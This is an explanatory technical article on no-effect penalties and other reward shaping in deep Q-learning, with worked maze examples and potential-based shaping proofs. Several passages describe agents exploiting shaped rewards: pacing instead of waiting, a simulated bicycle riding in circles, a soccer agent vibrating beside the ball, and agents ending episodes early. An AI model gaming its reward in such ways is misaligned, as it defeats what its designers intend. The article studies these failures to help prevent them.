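# Penalties for actions that change nothing in deep Q-learning, and the unintended incentives they create

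## Deep Q-learning and shaped rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error without being shown the right action. The agent acts in an environment such as a game, a simulated building or a computer network. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and its task is to collect as much reward as it can over time.

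Agents waste many of their actions, especially early in training. For example, a simulated robot drives into a wall and stays where it was, or a program playing a text game types a command the game does not understand. A no-effect action leaves the state of the environment, or the agent's observation of it, unchanged. Programmers commonly discourage such actions with a no-effect penalty, a small fixed amount subtracted from the reward each time one occurs. The penalty takes a few lines of code and is meant to speed up learning, but it also changes the quantity the agent maximises, so it can change what the agent learns to do.

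### A maze as a decision process

A simple example is a maze on a grid of squares, with walls between some of them and an exit in one corner. The state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, which here is just the agent's square. The actions are moves north, south, east and west. A move into a wall leaves the agent in place, and a transition like this, from a state back to itself, is called a self-loop. Reaching the exit earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which is one run through the maze. Every other move earns 0.

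A policy gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The states, the actions, the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The maze meets this condition when the state is the agent's square. If the exit opened only for an agent that had picked up a key, the state would also have to include whether the agent has the key.

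Most versions of the problem also have a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the exit is worth 1 to an agent whose next move reaches it, 0.9 to an agent one square further back, and about 0.39 to an agent that needs ten moves. Without discounting, an escape after ten thousand moves in this maze would be worth as much as an escape after ten, so the agent would gain nothing by hurrying.

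Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, finds a good policy by estimating Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the discounted total reward expected from taking that action there and acting well afterwards. The state value V(s) is the Q-value of the best action in state s. In its simplest form the agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, and after every move it corrects one entry:

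Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state the agent was in, a the action it took, r the reward it received and s′ the state it ended up in. The maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′, so max Q(s′, a′) is the agent's current estimate of V(s′). The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the target, a new estimate of the action's value. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry Q(s, a) moves towards the target.

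Suppose every entry starts at 0, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. When the agent first steps through the exit, the target is just the reward of 1, because the episode ends there, and the entry for that move rises to 0.1. In the next episode, a move into the square beside the exit has a target of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and its entry rises to 0.009. Higher values spread backwards from the exit in this way, one square at a time. Until the first escape, a push against a wall and a step in the right direction have the same value in the table. A no-effect penalty lowers the entry for a push against a wall the first time the agent tries it, so the agent can start learning before it finds the exit.

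The agent must also sometimes try actions that do not yet look good. The usual rule, ε-greedy, picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest Q-value. The *Action Masking in the Taxi Environment* tutorial from Gymnasium, a software library of practice environments, uses α = 0.1, γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, which are typical settings for a small grid.

### From a table to a network

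That grid is Gymnasium's *Taxi*, in which a taxi on a five-by-five map picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. It has 500 states and six actions, so the table holds 3,000 numbers. A table would not work for video games. An Atari 2600 screen has 210 by 160 pixels in 128 colours, so the agent will hardly ever see the same picture twice. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2013) replaced the table with a neural network, the deep Q-network or DQN, which takes in recent screens and outputs one Q-value for each action. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between its output for the chosen action and the same target as before.

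Q-learning had a poor record with neural networks, and its estimates could grow without limit. One cause is that consecutive moves resemble each other. Another is a feedback loop. If the network currently favours moving left, most new experience comes from the left-hand side, and the network then trains on that experience. DQN therefore stores its experience in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. In the Atari work, the buffer held the most recent million frames, and each training step used 32 stored transitions. For exploration, Mnih and colleagues began with entirely random play and lowered ε to 0.1 over the first million of ten million frames.

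The remaining part, the target network, addresses a problem with the update. The target includes the network's own estimate of the next state's value, so every change to the weights also changes the target. DeepMind's 2015 version of DQN computes the target from a second network, which copies the main network's weights at intervals and keeps them fixed in between. Bista's textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the purpose as "slowing down the moving target".

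Correcting one entry in a Q-table leaves the others unchanged, but in a network the same weights produce every Q-value, so training on one action also shifts the values of other actions. *Delay Constrained Buffer-Aided Relay Selection in the Internet of Things* (2020) points this out for radio relays, where an action can be invalid in one state and valid in the next. The weights are also shared across states, so a penalty for pushing west against a wall may, at least for a while, lower the value of going west in a similar-looking square where the way is open.

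Scores differ enormously between Atari games, and Mnih and colleagues wanted to train DQN with one learning rate for all of them. During training they therefore turned every positive reward into 1 and every negative reward into −1, and left 0 unchanged. They acknowledged that this prevents the agent from telling a large reward from a small one. The 2015 paper describes the step as clipping rewards at 1 and −1, but a program that only clips values outside that range would leave a penalty of −0.1 unchanged instead of turning it into −1.

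If a game gives a reward of 10 for a treasure and a penalty of 0.1 for an action with no effect, one treasure offsets 100 useless actions, ignoring discounting. If the program clips rewards to the range −1 to 1, the treasure shrinks to 1 while the penalty stays at 0.1, so one treasure offsets only 10. Under the 2013 rule, both become 1 in size, so a single push against a wall cancels a treasure. Subtracting the penalty after clipping avoids that last result, but the treasure still shrinks. Even without a penalty, clipping "can result in qualitatively different behavior", according to *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, which proposes rescaling the learning targets instead.

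### Testing whether anything changed

In the maze, the agent observes its square, which is the whole state. An agent playing Atari receives only an observation, the picture on the screen, and not the game's internal memory. This is called partial observability. For instance, a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. Mnih and colleagues therefore gave the network the last four frames together, in grey and at a reduced size.

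A no-effect penalty needs a test for whether an action changed anything, and the test can only compare what the program can access. In a maze, it compares the agent's position before and after the move. That works as long as position is the whole state. If the agent can also pick up a key without moving, the test will penalize it for doing so.

When observations are images, the program compares frames to decide whether an action changed anything, and it can be wrong in either direction. If a clock ticking in the corner makes every frame different, the penalty never applies. If a switch opens a door off-screen, the picture stays the same and the agent is penalized for a useful action. The result also depends on whether the program compares single frames or stacks of frames. Suppose an agent walks up to a wall and starts pushing, and nothing else on the screen moves. Single frames match after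 the first push. Stacks of four match only after the fourth, because until then the earlier stack still includes a frame of the agent walking.

When observations are text, a program can compare them as strings. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) checks each new observation against all those the agent has already seen in the same episode. This catches more repeats than a comparison with the previous step alone, such as when an agent walks back into a room and reads the same description again.

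### Three charges that look alike

Reward shaping adds rewards or penalties to a task's own reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes the aim of shaping as speeding up learning or steering the agent "without substantially altering the optimal policy". With a no-effect penalty of size c, the agent learns from r − c when an action leaves the state unchanged (s′ = s) and from the task's reward r otherwise.

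Programmers use two other penalties for much the same purpose, and the three are easy to confuse. One applies to every step, including good actions, and so favours short routes. In Gymnasium's Taxi environment, each ordinary move gives a reward of −1, and so does driving into a wall, even though the taxi stays where it is.

An invalid-action penalty applies to actions that break the environment's rules. The taxi loses 10 points instead of the usual 1 for trying to pick up or drop off the passenger where this is not allowed. To apply such a penalty, a program needs either access to the rules or notice that an action has broken them. *I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that* (2019), for example, adds a yes-or-no signal to the decision process that indicates to the agent whether the environment rejected its action.

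A no-effect penalty can be computed by comparing the state before and after an action, without knowing the rules. *An Intrusion Response System utilizing Deep Q-Networks and System Partitions* (2022), for example, describes a DQN that picks countermeasures against an attack on a computer system. The reward is −2 whenever an action leaves the state unchanged. Any other action receives a penalty between 0 and 2, depending on its running time and expense. The stated purpose of the −2 is to penalise invalid actions, meaning those whose preconditions fail. But the formula checks only whether the state changed, so a countermeasure that ran properly and left the state unchanged would also receive −2.

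Invalid actions can also change the state. In *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023), where agents attack and defend a simulated network, the software replaces each invalid choice with a random valid action, so the network may well change after an attacker's invalid choice. The table shows which actions each penalty would apply to if a designer used it alone.

| What happens | Cost on every step | Invalid-action penalty | No-effect penalty |
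|---|---|---|---|
| The taxi drives into a free square | charged | free | free |
| The taxi drives into a wall | charged | free | charged |
| The taxi tries to pick up a passenger who is elsewhere | charged | charged | charged |
| The software swaps an invalid attack for a valid one, which changes the network | charged | charged | free |

### What the agent maximises

The designer adds a no-effect penalty to make learning faster, but the agent has no access to that intention and maximises the reward it receives, penalty included. The central question is therefore when faster learning still leads to the intended behaviour and when the penalty creates an unintended incentive. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* warns that each component added to a shaped reward gives the policy something new to exploit. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) lists "stagnation penalties" among the additions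 that are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Potential-based shaping, a restricted form of added reward, has this guarantee.

A penalty can be harmful if it changes which policy is best. For example, suppose the maze has a gate that opens every tenth step, and the agent can't observe the time. The agent should stand in front of the gate and wait. But a no-effect penalty subtracts c from the reward for each step of waiting and nothing for pacing between two squares, so an agent that learns well will pace.

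A penalty can also do harm without changing the best policy, if the agent never finds that policy. The network-attack experiment looks like a case of this, although it penalized invalid actions and used A2C, which trains a policy directly, rather than DQN. An attacker trained against an undefended network scored 283 with no penalty for invalid actions, but 0 with a penalty of 1 for each, because it settled on actions that were always valid and earned nothing. An attacker that chose only valid and useful actions would have incurred no penalties and kept its rewards, so the penalty probably did not make earning nothing the best policy, at least if the attacker could tell from its observations which actions were valid. To learn which attacks worked, though, it had to try some that failed, and each failure now reduced its reward by 1.

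## A small maze: why an agent keeps pushing against a wall, and what a penalty changes

In the same maze, the reward at the exit is still 1, but γ is now 0.99. The agent is ten moves from the exit, in a square with a wall on one side and open floor on the other three. On the shortest route, the reward arrives with the tenth move, nine steps after the first, so the state value V(s) and the Q-value of the best move are both 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.9135.

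A push against the wall earns nothing and leaves the agent in s, where it can still take the best route one step later. The Q-value of the push is therefore γV(s) = 0.9044. Its action gap, the amount by which it falls short of the best move, is

V(s) − γV(s) = (1 − γ)V(s) = 0.0091

Stepping back takes the agent to a square eleven moves from the exit, so that action's Q-value is 0.99¹¹ = 0.8953. Pushing against the wall wastes one step and stepping back wastes two, so pushing ranks second.

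*I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that* derives the same relation for actions that the environment rejects, and notes that deep reinforcement learning usually sets γ between 0.99 and 0.999. At 0.999, the gap in this square is only 0.001. The gap also shrinks with distance from the exit. With γ = 0.99, it is 0.0037 a hundred moves away.

### A small error, repeated for ever

The gap is small because a Q-value assumes that the agent takes the action once and acts well afterwards. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2016) points out that, for any action other than the best, this may not be the value of a policy the agent could consistently follow. An agent that always pushes in s never leaves s, so its policy is worth 0, not 0.9044. The paper's example is an endless supply of cake. Each slice earns 1 but has a one-in-two chance of moving the agent permanently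 to a bad state. The Q-value of eating assumes one slice and then abstinence, so it is lower than the Q-value of abstaining by only a tiny amount ε. An estimate that is wrong by ε can make the agent eat every time, which is the worst policy available.

Farahmand's *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* shows that for a choice between two actions, errors smaller than half the gap between their values cannot change which one has the higher estimate. In the maze, half the gap is 0.0046, so to guarantee the correct ranking, the network must get both values right to within about half a percent. Because the network shares its weights across actions and squares, errors of that size are plausible.

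Farahmand also notes that when a gap is tiny, choosing the wrong action loses little. A single push loses only 0.0091, but it leaves the agent in the same state with the same estimates, so the agent pushes again and loses the same amount. The discounted sum of these losses is 0.0091/(1 − 0.99) = 0.9135, the entire value of the square.

If the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate and its weights no longer change, it will push forever. Random actions hide the problem. With ε = 0.1 and three open directions, the agent has a 7.5% chance of moving away at each step, so it escapes after about 13 steps on average. Someone who switches off exploration to measure what the agent has learned may find it stuck. *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* (2022), which trains networks to choose actions in planning problems, notes that choosing actions with some randomness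 helps to avoid such cycles. In its deterministic tests, one version of the policy keeps a record of the states it has visited and goes only to new ones.

Continued training corrects the error, but slowly. Suppose a Q-table has 0.92 for the push and the correct 0.9135 for the best move, with a learning rate of 0.1. Because the push has the highest entry, its target is computed from its own value, as 0.99 × 0.92. Each push therefore lowers the entry by only a tenth of a percent, and the agent needs eight pushes before the best move has the highest entry, compared with one push if there is a penalty of 0.1.

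An agent can also loop because it lacks information, and better estimates do not always fix this. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) describes a tree of choices with a reward at one of two ends. The agent does not know which end has the reward. A deterministic agent without memory follows the same path every time, so it finds the reward in only one of the two cases. Its expected return is about half of what a policy that visits both ends can get.

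### The same square with a penalty

A no-effect penalty of 0.1 lowers the push from 0.9044 to 0.8044 and leaves the other moves as they were.

| Move, ten moves from the exit | Q-value without penalty | Q-value with penalty | Gap without penalty | Gap with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the exit | 0.9135 | 0.9135 | – | – |
| Against the wall | 0.9044 | 0.8044 | 0.0091 | 0.1091 |
| Backwards | 0.8953 | 0.8953 | 0.0182 | 0.0182 |

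The gap for the push grows about twelvefold, so the network can now be wrong by up to 0.054 on both values without ranking the push above the best move. But stepping backwards is now the second-best move, and its gap has not changed, so the smallest gap in the square has only doubled. Errors just above 0.009 are still enough to send the agent the wrong way.

Unlike a penalty for actions that change nothing, a step cost applies to every action. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) compared rewards on a line of 60 states with γ = 0.95, where the agent starts at the left end and the goal is at the right. The action gap was about 0.0024 with only a reward of 1 at the goal, 0.0485 with only a cost of 1 per step, and 0.0509 with both. Q-learning was faster with either reward that included a step cost than with the goal reward alone.

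Their numbers match the left end of the line if moving left there leaves the agent in place, as moving into a wall does in the maze (0.95⁵⁹ × 0.05 = 0.0024). A no-effect penalty of 1 would remove the problem in that one state, but the smallest gap on the line would rise only to 0.0050, because moving left changes the state everywhere else and so is not penalized.

Step costs also help before the agent has found the goal. Sowerby and colleagues cite a 1993 result by Sven Koenig and Reid Simmons on Q-learning that starts with every entry at 0. If only the goal earns a reward, learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states. With a cost on every step, the number of steps needed grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. The value of each action the agent tries falls below the values of those it has not tried, so it keeps trying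 new ones. A no-effect penalty lowers only the values of pushes against walls, so the agent still chooses at random among moves that change its square until it first finds the exit.

Enlarging some gaps and not others may have a drawback. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports strong evidence that deep Q-learning does worse when gaps differ greatly in size from state to state. Its explanation is that training tends to even out the errors across states, while the accuracy needed varies with the gap. The paper calls for more experiments on this and did not test penalties for actions that change nothing.

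### When no best policy ever pays

*I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that* assumes that the best policy never takes a rejected action, because the agent would stay where it is. In the maze that is correct, and it makes the penalty harmless. The argument needs four conditions:

- A self-loop earns 0 before the penalty.
- V(s) is above 0 in every state where the agent can act.
- Each action in a given state either always loops or never does.
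- The test for "no effect" compares whole states.

Under these conditions, a looping action has the Q-value γV(s), which is less than V(s) because γ is below 1 and V(s) is positive. An optimal policy therefore never takes a looping action and never incurs the penalty, so adding the penalty doesn't change the policy's value.

No other policy can overtake the old best policies. The penalty only subtracts, so no policy is worth more than it was before, when none was worth more than V(s). The old best policies are therefore still best. The penalty doesn't create any new ones either. A policy that is best with the penalty must be worth V(s) in every state, and it is worth at least as much without the penalty, so it was already among the best. This is true for a penalty of any size.

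The proof concerns the best policies, but an agent that is still exploring does incur penalties. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses a five-by-five grid in which moving into a wall or the edge gives a reward of -1. Square A gives a reward of 10 and sends the agent to a square near the edge. For an agent that moves at random, the value of A is below 10 because the agent will probably run into the edge afterwards. Tabular Q-learning avoids this distortion because its target uses the best next action rather than the one the agent takes.

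### Ledges, lava and a car out of view

If a self-loop gives a reward of 0, the agent can repeat it forever for a return of 0, so V(s) cannot be negative. It is exactly 0 when every alternative has a negative return. Suppose the agent is on a ledge one square wide, and stepping off gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode. Without a penalty, the agent should push against the wall forever. With a penalty of 0.1 per push and a discount factor of 0.99, pushing forever has a return of −0.1/(1 − 0.99) = −10, so stepping off is better. The same is true of any penalty above 0.01.

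The task's own reward may also encourage standing still. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019) collects solutions to a contest to make a simulated skeleton walk. One team found that its agents stood still because the original reward deducted very little for not moving. The team multiplied the deduction by eight, up to a maximum of 12, so that the reward for standing still became slightly negative while moving at the right speed still gave 10. It wanted to change which behaviour was rewarded most, so a guarantee that this would stay the same was no use.

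On a slippery floor, the same action sometimes leaves the agent in place and sometimes moves it. In a grid that Sowerby and colleagues took from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and to each side with probability 0.1. An agent on such a floor might have the exit to the north, lava to the east, and walls to the west and south. Reaching the exit gives a reward of 1, and touching the lava gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode.

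Walking north reaches the exit most of the time, but one attempt in ten slides the agent into the lava. Pushing west against the wall never leads to the lava. It usually leaves the agent where it is, and one push in ten slides it north through the exit. Without a penalty, pushing west until that happens is worth 0.917 and walking north is worth 0.777, so pushing against the wall is the better choice. A penalty of 0.1 reduces the first value to 0.092 and the second only to 0.766. The penalised agent therefore walks north, and ends up in the lava one time in nine. A penalty of 0.02 is enough to change its choice.

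The last condition fails when part of the state is hidden. Suppose an agent at the side of a road can only wait or cross, and a car is out of view. Crossing successfully earns a reward of 1, and failing ends the episode with no reward. Crossing now succeeds with probability 0.75, but after three steps the car will have passed and crossing is certain to succeed. The agent can remember how long it has waited, but the test compares only what the agent can see, and the empty road looks the same at every step.

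Crossing now is worth 0.75. Waiting is worth 0.99³ = 0.970 without the penalty. With a penalty of 0.1 it is worth

0.970 − 0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99²) = 0.673

so the penalised agent crosses at once and fails a quarter of the time. The switch happens at a penalty of about 0.074.

How much this matters depends on how much reward the agent loses by failing. *Learning Negotiating Behavior Between Cars in Intersections using Deep Q-Learning* (2018) trains a car to get through junctions. The reward for success shrinks with the time taken, so waiting also reduces it, but a collision subtracts 2. If failure subtracted 2 in the roadside example, crossing now would be worth only 0.25, and even the penalised agent would wait.

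### A bonus for change and a cost for time

The no-effect penalty is equivalent to subtracting c from the reward on every step and adding a bonus of c whenever an action changes the state. If the action changes the state, the two cancel and the agent receives r; otherwise, it receives r − c.

In a task that never ends, subtracting c from the reward at every step lowers every value by the same c/(1 − γ). This does not change the ranking of actions, so the penalty and the bonus have the same best policies. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) uses this kind of constant shift in deep Q-learning, where it acts like a change to the network's initial values. Subtracting a constant makes untried actions look better than tried ones, which encourages exploration.

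When episodes can end, however, a constant shift can change the best policy, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent that ends the episode stops receiving the penalty or bonus, so the shift no longer affects all behaviour equally. The table shows how large the difference can be in the maze, giving the value of three ways of behaving, starting ten moves from the exit, with c = 0.1.

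| Behaviour | Task reward only | Bonus for change | Cost on every step | No-effect penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the exit | 0.914 | 1.870 | −0.043 | 0.914 |
| Pace between two squares forever | 0 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Push against the wall forever | 0 | 0 | −10 | −10 |

With the bonus alone, pacing is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, while walking to the exit is worth 1.87, bonuses included, so the agent's best policy is never to leave. A bonus only slightly above 0.01 is enough to make pacing worth more than walking to the exit from any position in this maze.

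Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, found a similar incentive in agents that learn by imitating an expert. If every step resembling the expert's earns the same positive reward, an agent can follow the expert almost to the goal and then alternate between right and wrong steps there. They show algebraically that this gives a higher discounted return than finishing whenever γ is above about 0.618.

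The contest team in *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* used only penalties for a related reason. In trials with positive rewards, its agents learned to collect what the team called "fake rewards".

Bonuses for movement can still be useful if they are small enough. *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gave an agent in a shooting game a small reward proportional to the distance it had travelled since the last step. The paper reports that the agent explored the map faster and no longer turned in circles. Running back and forth would have earned this reward too, but the agent also received rewards for kills and for picking up objects.

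### Pacing, fidgeting and giving up

Under the no-effect penalty, walking back and forth earns 0, which is never better than a route to the exit but is 10 more than pushing against the wall earns. An agent that has not yet learned where the exit is can therefore avoid the penalty by pacing. It is then just as stuck as before, and the penalty has no further effect on it.

The agent can also pace instead of waiting, as at the gate that opens every tenth step. If the agent at the roadside can step back and return, it can do this twice while the car passes and then cross. That takes four steps, incurs no penalty and is worth 0.99⁴ = 0.961, more than crossing at once. Whether the penalty makes an agent act too soon or only move needlessly depends on whether it has a harmless way to change what it sees.

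Several methods make such movement less rewarding. *RIDE* (Raileanu and Rocktäschel, 2020) rewards an agent for changing a learned summary of the state. To stop the agent going back and forth, it divides this reward by the square root of the number of times the agent has already been in the new state during the episode. With a bonus of 0.1 in the maze, this division would reduce the value of pacing from 10 to about 2.2. That is still more than the exit is worth, so the size of the bonus matters here too.

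*Don't Do What Doesn't Matter* (2021) bases the bonus on the action instead. An action that has rarely changed anything earns a large bonus when it does, while one that always changes the state earns none. Opening a door would then earn more than taking a step. In a test where agents trained on this bonus without the task's reward, they still obtained that reward 7% of the time, compared with 0.6% or less for RIDE and two other methods.

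A designer can also penalise pacing directly. *Sight Over Site* (2025), on robots that inspect objects, penalises the robot for staying within a small area for more than three steps in a row. Pacing between two neighbouring squares would trigger this penalty, but the three-step wait at the roadside would not.

Changes to the display can be as pointless as changes of position. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) analyses a machine with an alarm that rings once or never. At the start, the agent chooses either to inspect the machine or to play with it. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves the display off. Play keeps the display active, with digits that respond to button presses and colours that vary at random, but the display gives no information about the alarm.

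Viteri and colleagues prove that if rarely seen observations earn more reward, every optimal policy over 64 or more steps skips the inspection. A reward for having influence over the next observation leads to the same choice. They did not study penalties, but a no-effect penalty that compares successive observations would also favour play mode. After an inspection, the agent sees the same blank reading at every step until the alarm rings, and is penalised each time. In play mode, it can press a button that keeps the readings changing.

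Penalising repeated visits discourages pacing back and forth, but it also penalises an agent for backing out of a dead end. *Deep Q-Network Based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Binary Action Agents* (2020) includes a maze in which an agent earns 1 for reaching the target and loses 0.04 for an ordinary move, 0.75 for entering a blocked cell and 0.25 for returning to a visited cell. An agent five cells into a dead end loses at least 1.25 getting out, which is more than it would earn by reaching the target. The game ends once the agent's total reward falls below a threshold.

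An agent does best to end the episode when continuing would bring more in penalties than in reward. A penalty on every step creates this incentive most directly. Suppose the maze has a trapdoor next to the agent that ends the episode with no reward. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, taking the trapdoor is worth −0.1. Walking to the exit is still slightly better from ten moves away, at −0.043, but from eleven moves away it is worth −0.142, so the agent should take the trapdoor.

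*Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning* (2014) subtracts a constant from every reward to encourage exploration, and notes that this drives agents to finish episodes as fast as they can. *DERAIL* (2020) uses a three-state task to test for such a bias in learning algorithms. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to the third and end the episode. It should alternate if the reward for every step is 1 and leave if it is −1. A no-effect penalty would not affect this task, because alternating always changes the state.

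The penalty has the same effect as a step cost when the agent has no choice but to wait. Suppose the only way out is a gate that opens after ten steps, nothing visible changes until then, and the agent has no room to pace. The penalties for waiting total 0.956, which is more than the 0.904 the exit is then worth, so an agent that can end the episode without a penalty should do so. If the gate opened after nine steps, waiting would still be worth it.

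Jena and colleagues saw agents end episodes early in experiments with small grid worlds, where the rewards were negative at every step. In two of the worlds, the episode could end only at the goal. The negative rewards helped there, and the agents learned to reach the goal even when the reward carried no information about the expert's behaviour. The other three worlds also had ways to end the episode without success, such as opening the wrong door or touching lava. Agents with negative rewards learned worse policies in those worlds, which the researchers attribute to the incentive to finish early.

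## The bicycle that rode in circles: which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged

In the maze, a large enough bonus for changing squares makes pacing back and forth worth more than leaving. A simulated cyclist fell into a similar loop in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998). The agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal a kilometre away. It learned with Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that computes each target from the action the agent takes next instead of the best one.

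An agent that can barely stay upright will almost never reach a goal that far off, so a reward at the goal alone teaches it very little. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm therefore also rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal, but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

A bicycle riding in a circle heads towards the goal for about half of each lap and away from it for the other half. The agent was rewarded for the first half and not penalised for the second, so every lap gave it a net reward. Randløv and Alstrøm recognised that their reward function encouraged the circling. More training would not have helped, because the agent was already doing what it was rewarded for. The remedy is to make the penalty for riding away equal to the reward for riding towards the goal.

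Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), use an example with four positions in a row and a goal at the end. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If a designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 by going forward and back. Repeating this often enough earns more than reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step back, the round trip gives −2, as it did before the designer added anything. The added rewards then total 9 by the time the agent reaches the goal, however much it wanders.

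About twenty years after the bicycle experiment, newer algorithms trained a single agent to balance and steer without shaping. Bellemare and colleagues also used the bicycle to test a change to the learning rule itself.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a similar failure in a soccer-playing agent. The designers rewarded the agent for touching the ball because possession matters in soccer. The agent learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as it could.

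### Rewards that cancel along a path

Ng and colleagues traced failures like these to added rewards that do not come from a potential. A potential Φ gives every state a number, and the added reward for going from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's own discount factor. Φ can be any function of the state, though designers usually choose one that is higher in states that look closer to the goal. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F to a task's reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

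The proof follows the added rewards along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second step's added reward is γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), and discounting multiplies it by γ, which gives γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel. The same happens at every later step, so after n steps the total is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the path never ends, the first term shrinks to 0, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. The total is then −Φ(s₀) for every path that starts at s₀, so the agent cannot increase it by going in loops.

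The same holds for a path that starts in s with any particular action a. The shaped Q-value is therefore

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Every action in s loses the same amount, so the best action stays the best. The relation also holds for policies that are not optimal, so a policy that falls short of the best by 0.05 still does so by the same amount with shaping.

The benefit of a good potential is clearest when Φ is the state value V itself. In the maze, ten moves from the exit, a step towards the exit then earns an added reward of 0, a push against the wall earns −0.0091 and a step backwards earns −0.0182. These are the amounts by which each action falls short of the best one. The agent no longer has to wait for the exit's reward to spread back through the table, because it can tell from the reward for a single step whether the step was good. Anyone who knew V would have no need to train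 an agent, but a rough estimate of V can be easy to write down.

Ng and colleagues tried this on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. A move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random one otherwise, each step gave a reward of −1, and there was no discounting. An agent heading for the goal makes roughly 0.8 squares of progress per step, so they estimated V as minus the number of squares to the goal divided by 0.8. On a ten-by-ten grid, the start is 18 squares from the goal, so its potential is −22.5. They tested this potential and half of it. Both sped up learning, although the halved one was wrong by a factor of two.

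In a second grid, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach the goal. If the whole task takes about t steps and the agent has completed n of its five stages, the potential is −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5. It starts at −0.9t and rises by t/5 with each flag collected, reaching −0.1t when only the goal remains. Touching a flag raises the potential only when it advances the task, whereas a flat bonus for each touch could have led the agent to go back and touch the same flag again.

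### Where an episode ends

If a path stops in a final state sₙ, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) does not shrink to 0 and depends on where and when the agent stopped. To remove this problem, the potential of every terminal state must be 0, according to a 2017 result by Marek Grześ that Müller and Kudenko cite. They also apply this rule to the state in which a training program cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps.

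The maze with a trapdoor shows why. Suppose Φ is 10 in every square, including the exit and the trapdoor. Each move then adds 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1, which is an ordinary penalty per step, and an agent that is eleven moves from the exit and next to the trapdoor does best by taking the trapdoor. If Φ is instead 0 at the exit and the trapdoor, the move that ends the episode adds −10 instead of −0.1. Taking the trapdoor and wandering forever are then both worth −10, while walking eleven moves to the exit is worth −10 + 0.904. The exit is best again, by the same margin as in the unshaped maze.

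The correction can still make learning slow. The agent's first escape brings a reward of 1 − 10 = −9, while every other move it has tried brought a reward of −0.1. If all its estimates started at 0, it will avoid the exit until it has spent long enough inside to lower its estimates for staying there. Müller and Kudenko warn that adding a constant to the potential can also distort learning in this way, making the agent rush towards any ending or avoid all of them, depending on the constant's sign.

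Potentials can also change during training. In 2012 Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved that the best policies stay the same if the added reward is γ times the potential s′ has when the agent arrives there, minus the potential s had when the agent arrived in s. Each potential is then added to the sum once and subtracted one step later with the same value, so the two terms cancel. If a program updates Φ in between and subtracts the new value, they no longer do.

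### Why nothing else is always safe

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any added reward without the potential-based form makes a worse policy look best in some task. Someone who knows nothing about a task can therefore safely multiply its rewards by a positive constant or add potential-based rewards, but no other addition is safe in every task.

Their proof allows for tasks in which any state can follow any other. A designer usually knows that some transitions are impossible. In a maze, for instance, the agent cannot jump from one corner to another. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) showed that this knowledge often doesn't make other added rewards safe. Its version of the proof rules out impossible transitions beforehand and needs only one condition: if the agent might get from a state s to either of two states, there must be different actions that could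 take it to each. A grid with walls in unknown places meets this condition, so potential-based rewards are still the only additions that are safe for every layout of the walls and every task reward.

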